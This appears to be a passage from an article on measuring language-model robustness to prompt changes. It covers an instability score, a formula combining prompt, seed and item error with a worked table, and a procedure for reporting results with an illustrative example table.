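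The 50 open models had IPS scores between 1.268 and 1.752. Even the lowest score corresponds to a contribution changing by a factor of about 4.5 without reversing. In the examples Qin and colleagues examined, 60–80% of the strong contributions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. Lower IPS was associated with instruction tuning, larger size, a few worked examples in the prompt, and a dense architecture, in which every parameter takes part in each computation. All four mainly stabilised contributions from small sets of words and had little effect on those from large sets.

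The meaning of the instability is less clear. The contributions add up exactly to the model's score, but they would for any function under this formula, so this isn't evidence that the model computes its answer from them. The measure also gives the doubling of a small contribution the same weight as the doubling of a large one. IPS is lower when a model's answers are more consistent, so it does capture something relevant. But Qin and colleagues compared base models with instruction-tuned ones, so their result on fine-tuning shouldn't be applied to a model tuned on one task with one prompt. For now, IPS is more useful for research on open models than as a number in an evaluation report.

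### Adding up the errors

A score over several prompts still needs an error estimate, and at least three sources of error contribute. The tester has tried only some of the possible prompts, fine-tuned with only some of the possible random seeds, and used only some of the possible test items. If these act independently, and every model sees every prompt and item, the squared standard error of the average score is roughly

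SE² = σ_P²/K + σ_F²/F + a(1 − a)/J.

K, F and J are the numbers of prompts, fine-tuning seeds and items. σ_P and σ_F are the standard deviations across prompts and seeds, and a is the accuracy. For example, suppose σ_P is 4 points, σ_F is 2 points and a is 80%, with one prompt, one seed and 1,000 items. The terms are then 4² = 16, 2² = 4 and 0.8 × 0.2/1,000 = 0.00016, or 1.6 in squared percentage points. Their sum is 21.6, and its square root is about 4.6 points.

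| Prompts | Seeds | Items | Prompt term | Seed term | Item term | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 16 | 4 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 3 | 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 3 | 1,000 | 0.16 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 3 | 4,000 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

Going from one prompt to ten removes most of the error, but going from ten to a hundred barely helps. The item term stays at 1.6 because all the prompts share the same 1,000 items. If that sample contains too many hard tweets, the score is too low under every prompt, and averaging across prompts doesn't correct it. The last two rows reach about the same precision, but the one with more items needs 120,000 answers and the one with more prompts needs 300,000.

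The formula is exact only if the model gets each item either right under every prompt or wrong under every prompt. If some items' results change between prompts, averaging over prompts removes part of the item noise, so the formula slightly overstates the error. It also assumes that each prompt raises or lowers every seed's score by the same amount.

The value for σ_F has to come from real runs because it varies widely between tasks. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The standard deviation of the score was 0.07 points on a large set of question pairs and 18.2 on a small set of sentence pairs, where some runs had probably failed to learn the task. Five seeds give only a rough estimate, and they do not measure the variation between pre-training seeds.

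Comparing two models on the same items is more precise than their separate errors suggest, because much of the item noise cancels. Suppose a fine-tuned model scores 80% and its base model 76% on the same 1,000 items, with only the fine-tuned model right on 7% of them and only the base model right on 3%. The item error of the difference is then about 1.0 point, compared with about 1.9 if each model were tested on a separate set of 1,000 items.

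### A procedure for reporting

1. Choose the statistic first, from the use the reader has in mind. For a model that the public will use, report the average with a low quantile or Reliable@k. For a capability limit, report the maximum on fresh items.
2. Fix the prompts, the scoring method and the rule for picking a checkpoint before seeing any test results. "The last checkpoint" is a rule, and so is "the best on the validation set". Picking the checkpoint that does best on the changed instructions turns those instructions into validation data.
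3. Keep answer-preserving and answer-changing tests apart, and give the score under the training instruction its own row.
4. Show the base model beside the fine-tuned one, on the same items, with a prompt that names the task and the labels.
5. Give the numbers of prompts, seeds and items, and the three error terms if possible. A reader can then see which further runs would make the result more precise.
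6. List the kinds of variation that nobody tested.

The following table shows what such a report might look like for a sentiment classifier. The numbers are invented.

| Test | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Training instruction | 85% | 95% |
| Ten paraphrases, average | 84% | 94% |
| Ten paraphrases, lowest | 70% | 91% |
| Right under all ten paraphrases | 62% | 90% |
| Renamed labels | 88% | 61% |
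| Inverted instruction | 82% | 9% |
| Other languages, long texts, text before the instruction | Not tested | Not tested |

Both models average 84.2% over the twelve changed prompts (the ten paraphrases, the renamed labels and the inversion). Reporting only this average would hide what fine-tuning improved and what it damaged. The last row is as important as the others, because a reader who sees ten paraphrases may assume that the tester varied everything else too.
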